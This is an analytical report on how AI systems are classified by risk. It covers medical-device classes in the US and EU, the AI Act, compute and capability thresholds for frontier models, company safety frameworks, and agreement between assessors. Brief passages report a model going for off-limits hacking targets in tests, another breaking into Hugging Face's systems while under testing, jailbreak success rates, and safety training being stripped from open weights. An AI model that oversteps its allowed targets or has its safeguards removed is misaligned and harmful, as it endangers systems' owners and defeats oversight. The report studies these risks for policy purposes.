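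| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software counts as treating or diagnosing if doctors act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it guides the next step, for example by sorting patients by urgency. It informs clinical management if it only supplies options or background.

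Stroke software that moves urgent scans up the queue is in category III. If it also determines whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke, and so whether a clot-dissolving drug would help or kill the patient, it is in category IV, the highest. The forum uses almost exactly this case as an example of category IV.

The diagnosis tool is harder to place because doctors may use it for anything from hay fever to sepsis. The forum's rule categorises software by the most serious condition in its stated purpose. A broad tool is therefore in category II if it lists possibilities and category III if it steers the doctor towards one of them. A tool for hay fever alone is in category I either way.

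The chatbot has no category unless its maker gives it a medical purpose. Its category could then be surprisingly high, because the forum treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support. Even a chatbot that only informed people about serious conditions would be in category II.

The FDA refers developers to the matrix for further guidance but does not use it to assign its own classes. The matrix has more influence in the EU.

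### Rule 11 and the EU's device classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

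The words "could cause" are broad, since almost any medical decision could end badly in some chain of events. To make the rule usable, a coordination group of national device authorities matched the classes to the forum's matrix. In the critical row, software that treats or diagnoses is in class III, software that drives clinical management is in IIb and software that informs it is in IIa. The group's guidance puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images, to guide treatment, in class III. Software that only prioritises scans could reasonably fall in IIb.

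The US and the EU differ at both ends of the scale. Stroke software is in the middle class in the US and can be in the top class in the EU. The hay fever tool is in the lowest category of the matrix, and the US exempts it if doctors can check its reasoning. But the EU's Rule 11 puts it in class IIa, because software that informs a medical decision cannot be in class I.

The rule does not cover the chatbot because EU device law, like the AI Act, relies on intended purpose, and general-purpose software is not a device merely because people use it in health care. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that equipment for recording electrical activity in the brain was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose.

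### From device law into the AI Act

Article 6(1) of the AI Act, the route into the high-risk class for products, depends on a device's class under product law. It applies only where that law requires an outside assessment, which for medical software starts at class IIa. The law firm Taylor Wessing's note *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are automatically high-risk, and that only a narrow group that makers may certify themselves, such as some class I devices, might fall outside the high-risk class.

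The AI Act drops most of the detail in the device classes. The hay fever tool in class IIa and the stroke software in class III are both simply high-risk under the Act. But the Act does not change a product's original class, and the European Commission stresses that it builds on the existing classification. That is the best argument for Article 6(1). Doctors, manufacturers and inspectors have decades of experience with device classes, and a rival ranking of medical risk would probably have been worse than the Act's crude high-risk category.

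Manufacturers still objected to having to comply with two laws. According to Taylor Wessing, industry associations lobbied for AI requirements to apply through device law alone, and the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For products in that section, AI requirements come through the product's own law, and only a few articles of the Act apply directly. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, where the Act's high-risk duties apply in full alongside device law.

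The European Union has eased the overlap between the AI Act and device law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify which high-risk duties it will limit because product law already gives equivalent protection. The high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Triage of emergency patients is also on the Annex III list, and under the amended Act, providers of software that falls under both routes must follow the device-law procedure. More may change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

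| Scheme | Stroke software | Diagnosis tool for doctors | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Class II | Exempt if it offers options and a doctor can check the basis | No class without a medical purpose |
| Regulators' matrix | III, or IV if it determines the type of stroke | I to III, depending on conditions covered and role | No category without a medical purpose |
| EU device law | IIb or III | Usually IIa or IIb | Not a device without a medical purpose |
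| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Duty to disclose that it is AI |

### Two meanings of "safety component"

The stroke software is high-risk as a product in its own right. AI that is only part of a product has to be a "safety component" to be high-risk, and EU laws define that term in different ways. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) mentions earlier legal research that found similar inconsistencies between the AI Act's definitions of central terms and those in other EU legislation.

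Under the AI Act, a component qualifies as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires both, and also requires that the component be sold separately and that the machine be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The Lifts Directive has no general test, only a list of a lift's safety components, such as door locks and devices that limit overspeed. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that only the AI Act's definition counts for classification under the Act.

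One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that controls when a lift's doors close. Its purpose may be to keep the lift running efficiently, but it is a safety component under the AI Act if a malfunction could injure someone. Since lifts need outside assessment, the system is high-risk. Door-timing software is not on the Lifts Directive's list of safety components. If the AI Act used that list, the software would not be high-risk, even though the danger would be the same.

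The July 2026 amendment tried to clarify the definition. A component now performs a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify. However, under another new paragraph, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies whatever its purpose. Taylor Wessing calls the new definition narrower, but the Commission had already interpreted the old wording in much the same way in its May draft, so the practical change may be small.

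If AI in a CT scanner adjusts the radiation dose to produce sharper images, its maker could describe it as image optimisation. It is still a safety component if a fault could give patients a harmful dose. AI that only predicts how many scans a hospital department will need next week is not a safety component.

### A doctor who checks

The US exemption, the matrix and the FDA's rules for stroke alerts all depend on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The FDA itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which can lead doctors to follow bad advice or miss a problem because no alert appeared.

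Automation bias can have a large effect on doctors' judgments. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 46%. These were laboratory readings of mammograms, so the results may not apply to a tool that suggests diagnoses, but they cast doubt on a rule that treats a doctor's review as a dependable safeguard.

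Still, there is a good case for the exemption. It covers drug-interaction warnings, vaccination reminders and lists of treatments from published guidelines, and hospitals would have fewer of these tools if each one needed FDA review. Doctors also know things about a patient that are not in the record. The FDA denies the exemption when doctors have too little time to check the software's advice or can't see the evidence behind it. But the exemption doesn't require any test of whether doctors actually check. The FDA notes only that some developers may need to test usability.

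Classification under Rule 11 depends less on the doctor. The class is set by how much harm could result from a decision based on the software's information, no matter how careful the user is.

### A purpose that matches real use

Both device laws classify software by the use its maker intends. This works well for a stroke tool that hospitals install for one job, but badly for a chatbot, because users decide what to ask it. The company can see that they are asking about chest pain and still disclaim any medical purpose. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's August paper lists uncertainty about the limits of intended use among the risks of generative AI devices.

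The strongest reason to keep intended purpose as the test is that the alternatives are hard to limit. If use alone made something a device, search engines and kitchen scales would need FDA review as soon as enough patients relied on them. A maker can control its product's stated purpose, and an inspector can compare that purpose with the maker's advertising. A company that disclaims medical use also gives up the legal right to advertise its chatbot as a diagnostic tool. These are reasons to use the rule to decide who has to comply, but they are not evidence that a chatbot outside the rule is safe to consult about chest pain.

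The August paper contains one possible answer. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" that would evaluate generative AI devices somewhat the way doctors are evaluated. Regulators would then have to find out what the software can do, but would still have to decide which chatbots to examine.

### Resemblance to an approved device

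The 510(k) procedure treats similarity to an older device as evidence of safety, but small differences can add up. Suppose the first stroke tool detects 90% of blockages, and each new tool may detect one percentage point less than its predicate. After ten steps, a tool that detects only 80% could reach the market, though no reviewer approved a ten-point drop. In practice, special controls and performance tests limit this, and reviewers can object to a weak tool. Even so, the US Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace the procedure, because it was designed to establish equivalence to older devices, not safety and effectiveness.

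Defenders of clearing a device because it resembles an earlier one, called the predicate, can point to the time this saves. Once doctors have used one kind of stroke alert for years, regulators know how it tends to fail and can concentrate on what is new. Requiring a full clinical trial for each competing product or improved version would keep better tools from patients for years. Relying on resemblance is a reasonable tradeoff when the predicate has good evidence behind it and the new tool works in much the same way. The second condition is harder to meet with generative AI. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, a generative system can produce many different outputs, and these may change over time, which makes it harder to evaluate.

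### Utah's staged trials

Utah has an office that can temporarily relax state rules for a company testing an AI product. Under one agreement with the office, Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs before the system could work alone.

A second pilot, which started on 5 October 2026, goes further by letting the AI issue new prescriptions. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system, from Nolla Health, treats acne and can choose only from a short list of topical drugs. A doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Doctors then review decisions after they are made, up to the 500th, and check a weekly sample from then on.

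Utah used something like a class when it limited the pilot to acne creams, since mistakes with them are seldom dangerous. But the amount of supervision depends on how the system performs on real patients, which isn't how any of the device classes work. The FDA has moved in the same direction as Utah. Its TEMPO pilot lets some makers of digital health devices skip authorisation before sale while they collect performance data. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

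The size of the stages limits what they can show. If doctors find no dangerous prescription among the first *n*, the highest error rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean prescriptions, and 0.6% after 500. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it would not be for blood thinners, where one error in 200 could mean a death. Reviewing doctors can also spot a wrong drug more easily than a wrong diagnosis, which may become apparent only when the patient fails to improve.

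The other schemes would probably classify the system before such results were available. The regulators' matrix puts software that treats a non-serious condition in category II from the start. In the EU, Rule 11 would put the acne system in class IIa, and so in the AI Act's high-risk class, before its first patient. In the US, Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe but not federal device law, and software that chooses treatments for patients looks like a device under the FDA's interpretation. Classification also lets other companies know in advance what they will have to do. The results of a staged trial apply to one system in one setting, and if Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 500th prescription, the earlier reviews would be much weaker evidence about the new version.

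## Frontier models, classified by computing power, capability or use

Regulators can classify a stroke alert by its single purpose. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, writes software, answers questions and carries out long tasks using other programs, and companies can build almost any product on it. It is a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. Schemes for such models mostly classify them by the computing power used to train them, how much money the developer makes, or what the model can do in tests, rather than by purpose.

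### Computing power and revenue

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less computation. The provider of a model classified this way has to test it, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

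California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ would be classed as having systemic risk in the EU but have no special status in California. Among developers of models covered by SB 53, only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

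A company's revenue does not affect how dangerous its models are. Anthropic, which supported the law, defends the revenue test as a way to spare small companies unnecessary burdens. This defense is reasonable as long as only rich companies can afford to train the most dangerous models.

Astra almost certainly falls under both laws. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in 2022, already took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both laws, covers models in either class.

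A great advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training starts. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they complete 10¹⁹ a second, so they pass the EU threshold after 10⁶ seconds, or less than 12 days, and the Californian threshold after about 116 days. The developer can therefore work out its duties without anyone having to make a judgement.

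The count is a poor guide to ability, however, and it gets worse with time. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the link between the two drifts as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which computing power and efficiency each grow threefold over the same period. If that period is a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is well below the EU line.

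Training compute also leaves out the computing power that people spend on using the model. In tests of hacking ability, a model completes more of an attack if testers let it work longer, and they have not found the point where this stops. Toh and Jain would use training compute only as a reason to raise a model's class, not to keep it low. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of leading AI companies, similarly suggests using compute to decide which models to examine, then comparing those models with a reference model to see whether their abilities have changed.

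### Government tests without a class

Neither NIST nor its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, assigns risk classes. CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It studies model abilities that matter for national security, mainly hacking and help with biological and chemical weapons. Companies give it access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

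CAISI measures and compares models but does not assign them risk classes. In September 2025, for instance, it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as comparable American agents to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. CAISI could test how well a model like Astra finds software flaws, and OpenAI could use the result as evidence. But CAISI would not conclude that the model was "Critical", a term from OpenAI's framework, or that it was safe to release, which remains the company's decision.

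### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's voluntary scheme for abilities that create new risks of severe harm, and cybersecurity is one of the three areas it tracks. "Critical" is the top class. A model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human intervention;
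- given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) stated that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), it believed that Astra had met the threshold. These different findings can lead to the same class because OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot show otherwise. A label in one of its announcements may therefore mean that OpenAI has seen the model reach that level, as it came to mean for Astra, or only that OpenAI cannot exclude it.

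The first evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to write attacks for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included information about those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by human experts, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

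This is strong evidence that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws. It is less clear whether Astra meets the first condition exactly as written, because one browser engine, one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI's summary also describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a little weaker than the framework's "without human intervention". The company said it based its verdict on the whole investigation, and the framework allows that kind of judgement.

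OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model was in the top class, having delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation during development, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. So this framework allows the release of a "Critical" model only with enough protection, whereas the EU bans AI systems in its top class.

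The definitions may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after its finding on Astra and after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Three companies' cyber thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in July 2026. It found that OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google's on how much harm it adds. It also found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, and that neither Google nor Anthropic has a counterpart to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Google and Anthropic had already replaced the versions that the paper used, so the table below relies on the newer texts, including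 version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Framework | Level | What a model must do to reach it | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Remove bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | The model's abilities |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical | Attack many well-protected critical systems through unknown flaws, or run a new kind of attack from a general goal, without human help | The model's abilities |
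| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm added, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | No cyber threshold | Nothing |

The contrast between OpenAI and Google remains after the update because Google did not change its cyber wording. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked" levels, but none for cyber. The contrast is not clear-cut, however, because Google calls its threshold a capability level but defines such levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Expert comparisons disagree about what type of threshold it is. The Frontier Model Forum's report lists it under "capability", while Anterola and colleagues classify it as based on outcomes.

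Anthropic's policy still has no cyber threshold. Version 3.4 has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for new ones, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. An earlier version mentioned cyberattacks but said that neither the exact threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. The Forum printed that wording as Anthropic's threshold on 13 February 2026, and Anthropic dropped it 11 days later.

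However, Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, which covers cyberattacks and has a tiered system for evaluating models against them. The finding is therefore true of Anthropic's voluntary policy but not of the company as a whole. Anthropic also says in its account of its policy changes (2026) that it remains free to take steps the policy doesn't require, such as pausing development. But without a threshold set in advance, outsiders don't know when to expect those steps. This mattered in spring 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than any OpenAI model in the hacking test that Anterola and colleagues used, and the policy had no cyber class for it.

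"Critical" has no counterpart at Google or in Anthropic's policy, but Meta, which is not one of the three companies compared here, has a fairly similar threshold. As the Forum listed it in February, that threshold is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them.

The Forum is more optimistic. It sees an emerging consensus around two dangers: AI that lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that runs entire attacks on its own. Anterola and colleagues see thresholds that differ too much for an outsider to compare. Both are right, since the companies largely agree on which dangers to worry about but not on how much danger should change a model's class. The Forum itself concedes that "significant" help, a word several companies use, has no settled meaning.

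The companies also measure added harm against different baselines. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI. In biology, OpenAI's legal framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a company from reasoning that each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it may take into account that competitors' similar models with weak safeguards are already public.

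The thresholds also trigger protections at different times. Google requires measures against misuse before the external release of a model that reaches its cyber level, but not for internal use or further development. It wants the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) kept secure throughout. OpenAI's top level also requires safeguards during development. This can matter, as the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing a model. Google covers some internal dangers through separate thresholds for misaligned models.

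### One test result, two verdicts

Suppose a model attacks a simulated company network without help and takes complete control in two of ten attempts. If the assessors accept that the network is "reasonably hardened", the model has automated a whole attack on such a target and crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold. The assessors do not need to know how many criminals would use the model or how much they would steal.

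Applying Google's threshold requires those further facts. As an example with invented figures, suppose each successful ransomware attack, in which a gang locks a company's files and demands a ransom, costs the victim $1 million.

| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Total harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without generative AI | 20,000 | 5% | $1.0 billion | – |
| With the model, first analyst | 22,000 | 6% | $1.32 billion | $0.32 billion |
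| With the model, second analyst | 30,000 | 8% | $2.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

Google's threshold doesn't define "severe scale" in dollars. If we borrow the $1 billion figure from SB 53, two analysts who have seen the same two successes in ten attempts still disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold. The first thinks gangs are limited mainly by the difficulty of collecting and laundering ransoms, so better hacking adds little and the model falls below it. The second thinks gangs are mainly short of skilled hackers, so the model crosses it.

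An outsider can check an ability threshold more easily, and a company cannot avoid it by predicting that criminals will be slow to adopt the model. However, a model can cross the threshold because of an ability that turns out to do little harm. Google's wording is closer to what people care about, but a company that wants to release a model can choose the first analyst's assumptions in good faith.

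### Converting ability into yearly harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor for all companies, with a shared way of measuring it. They would translate each company's threshold into expected harm per year. The harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts (N), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), times the harm from each success (h). The harm that AI adds is the difference between the world with the model and the world without it, summed over all kinds of attack:

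added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the success rate is itself the product of the chances at each one. If the chance of getting into the network is 0.5, of gaining administrator rights 0.4, of spreading to other machines 0.5 and of locking the files 0.8, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. A model that doubled the chance at the second stage would raise the total to 16%, while one that made the last stage certain would raise it only to 10%. This is why OpenAI's "High" wording about bottlenecks makes sense, and why a high score on a single skill is weak evidence of harm.

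A final factor adjusts for who can get the model. It is 1 for access through a public interface and less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It may be more than 1 for open weights, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

For cyberattacks, the paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. Under the paper's central assumptions, attackers' access to a model that can sometimes complete a whole attack would have to be limited to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were fully public, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that full public access would add about $67 billion a year in harm.

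Nobody can currently check that figure against crime statistics, because $67 billion is far smaller than the $900 billion gap between the low and high baseline estimates. The 1.5% also depends on the baseline, and would be about 7.5% if cybercrime cost $100 billion and 0.75% if it cost $1 trillion. Many of the other inputs are the paper's own assumptions, as it states. The units also differ, because SB 53's $1 billion refers to one incident and the paper's harm is a yearly total.

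Making the method reliable would require knowing how many attacks criminals attempt, how often they succeed against real, defended companies, and how much AI changes each number. It would also require knowing how often false identities get past a developer's customer checks, how often users break through the safeguards, and how likely the weights are to be stolen. Companies hold much of this information, and no outside body can compel them to share it for this purpose. For biological weapons, the paper concludes that there is too little evidence to set any number.

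The proposed floor starts with a test on a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over, and it does not depend on the dollar figures. Before 2026, no model had completed all 32 steps. By that spring, GPT-5.5 had done it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A model reaches the lowest level if its completion rate is distinguishable from zero within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-protected targets.

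The rule for "distinguishable from zero" requires the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But the rule uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%, so a single lucky run is enough to pass. The rule can also miss a capable model. If the true success rate is 5%, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. More attempts would help with the second problem, and a minimum rate above zero would fix the first, although the chosen rate would have to be justified.

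### How an outsider could check Astra's class

OpenAI judged its own model, and an outside tester could check part of that judgement on a simulated company network. The tester would harden the network without planting a way in, give Astra only the goal of taking control, and let it try 20 times. The tester would then repeat the exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not rated "Critical".

If Astra regularly took over the network by a route it devised itself, that would support the "Critical" rating. It would mainly be evidence for the second condition, a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given a general goal. The claim about many real critical systems would still rest on OpenAI's own work with browsers and operating systems.

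The strength of such a result as evidence would depend on how the test was set up. The tester should switch off the safeguards, because the class describes what the model can do, but the test would then not show how often a customer could get the same result from the released version. A network that nobody defended during the attack would be easier to take over than a real one. Giving the model some access at the start would also weaken the evidence, because the framework's wording covers attacks from beginning to end. But if Sol failed under the same conditions, an easy set-up alone could not explain Astra's success.

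### The same model as an office assistant

Suppose a software company builds an office assistant on Astra. The assistant drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches the customer's files. Its advertising doesn't mention recruitment, but a manager can give it 50 CVs and ask whom to interview.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general chatbot can count as high-risk if its provider has not clearly excluded uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring and credit assessment. Under medical device law, the chatbot is not a medical device as long as its provider gives it no medical purpose. A chatbot whose provider mentions neither hiring nor medicine could therefore be a high-risk AI system but not a medical device, even if people use it more for medical questions than for hiring.

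The Commission has good reason for its approach. The assistant can do exactly what a dedicated CV ranker does, and if silence were enough to avoid the class, every recruitment tool would have an incentive to present itself as a general assistant. The weakness is that a provider can exclude the use with one clear sentence in its terms. That sentence may not help if the company's advertising shows the assistant shortlisting candidates, because marketing counts towards the intended purpose. But an honest exclusion mainly shifts the duties to any employer who ignores it, and many employers will not know that they have taken them on.

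The assistant can thus be high-risk because of hiring while the model inside it is "Critical" because of hacking. Both can be right because the model's class concerns the worst that any user, or the model itself, could do with its abilities, while the system's class concerns people affected by ordinary use. If the provider replaces Astra with a much weaker model, the hacking class disappears but the hiring class remains, and the rankings may get worse. If it keeps Astra and blocks every request about job applicants, the hiring class may disappear, but the model is still as good at breaking into networks. The two risks also need different safeguards, since bias tests do nothing to stop hackers and a filter for malicious code does nothing for a rejected applicant.

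The two overlap when an assistant can open a company's files and run programs, because it could then misuse the hacking ability itself. OpenAI tested for this by giving models very hard hacking tasks with tempting but off-limits targets nearby. Sol went for those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is reassuring about Astra, but under the EU's list of uses, an office assistant built on Astra would be classified the same as an otherwise identical one built on Sol.

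Toh and Jain would combine the two approaches by putting a system in the highest tier that any of its features requires. A stated purpose could raise the tier but not lower it below the level that the model's abilities require. This would close the gap, but it has a serious drawback. An assistant built on Astra would probably be in the top tier, open only to vetted organisations, even if all it did was correct spelling.

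Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how well safeguards can separate harmless uses of a powerful model from dangerous ones. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker making ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring to the model's own refusals, so this calculation does not estimate the actual risk. It does show why a single refusal rate cannot justify treating the released product as a weaker model.

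### Open weights and companies without a framework

Refusals, filters and monitoring protect the public only while the developer runs the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can download, change and run them unsupervised. Such a model may have no risk class assigned by its developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, and Moonshot was not among them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a comparison by a campaign group, assessed eight developers against the EU's Code of Practice. It named a framework for each of the five American and British developers, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

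A company can release open-weight models and still have a framework. Meta and NVIDIA have both done so and are on METR's list. Google's framework explicitly allows the company to release the weights of a model that has reached a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Publishing a framework also does not guarantee its quality. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in 9 of the 12 policies and conditions for halting development in only 8. In late 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from each would have scored 52%. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, welcomed the new lower levels but objected that Google still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.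 These reviews grade the rules, so a low mark does not mean that a company's models are dangerous. The reviews also go out of date quickly. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The February 2026 version no longer promises that the company will follow its strictest recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

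Moonshot has no framework of its own, but its models can still be classified under the law. If it offers Kimi in the EU, the model is presumed to have systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. The Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, but not if they have systemic risk. A weakness of the threshold is that developers count the operations themselves. Outside testers can examine an open model more easily than a closed one, since they can download it without permission.

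Toh and Jain argue that testing an original model reveals little about the versions that others make from it. They cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. The class of an open model should therefore reflect the most dangerous version that someone could cheaply make.

OpenAI did this when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It first trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version did not reach "High". A developer like Moonshot could run the same test. But the result would hold only for the training methods available at the time, and if the developer later found a better method, it could not recall the copies.

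## How often people using the same scheme disagree

If one compliance officer at a bank puts a new product in the high-risk class of the EU AI Act and another puts it in the middle tier of the bank's own scheme, the difference may come from the officers as much as from the schemes. If two people who both use the Act disagree about one system in five, and two people using different schemes also disagree about one in five, that rate is no evidence that the schemes differ.

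### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how often different people applying the same scheme to the same system choose the same class, while validity is how well that class matches the system's actual risk. A rule that classed every product with an even serial number as high-risk would be almost perfectly reliable but have no validity. The EU's list of uses has a mild form of this problem, because people can agree that it covers every CV ranker without knowing how dangerous any particular one is.

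Poor reliability limits validity, because when two assessors put the same system in different classes, at most one of them is right. If they disagree on 20 of 100 systems, they have made at least 20 mistakes in 200 judgements, an average error rate of at least 10%. Reliability is also much easier to measure than validity. Measuring it requires only a second assessor, whereas measuring validity requires records of the harm that systems go on to cause.

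### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of systems on which two assessors agree, but that share can look impressive when the assessors are partly guessing. Suppose two people sort the same 100 systems:

| | Second assessor: high-risk | Second assessor: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high-risk | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First assessor: not high-risk | 10 | 65 | 75 |
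| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 systems. But each of them calls a quarter of the systems high-risk, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would also agree often. Both would say "high-risk" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of systems and "not high-risk" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, so chance alone gives 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the assessors got from chance towards perfect agreement:

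kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

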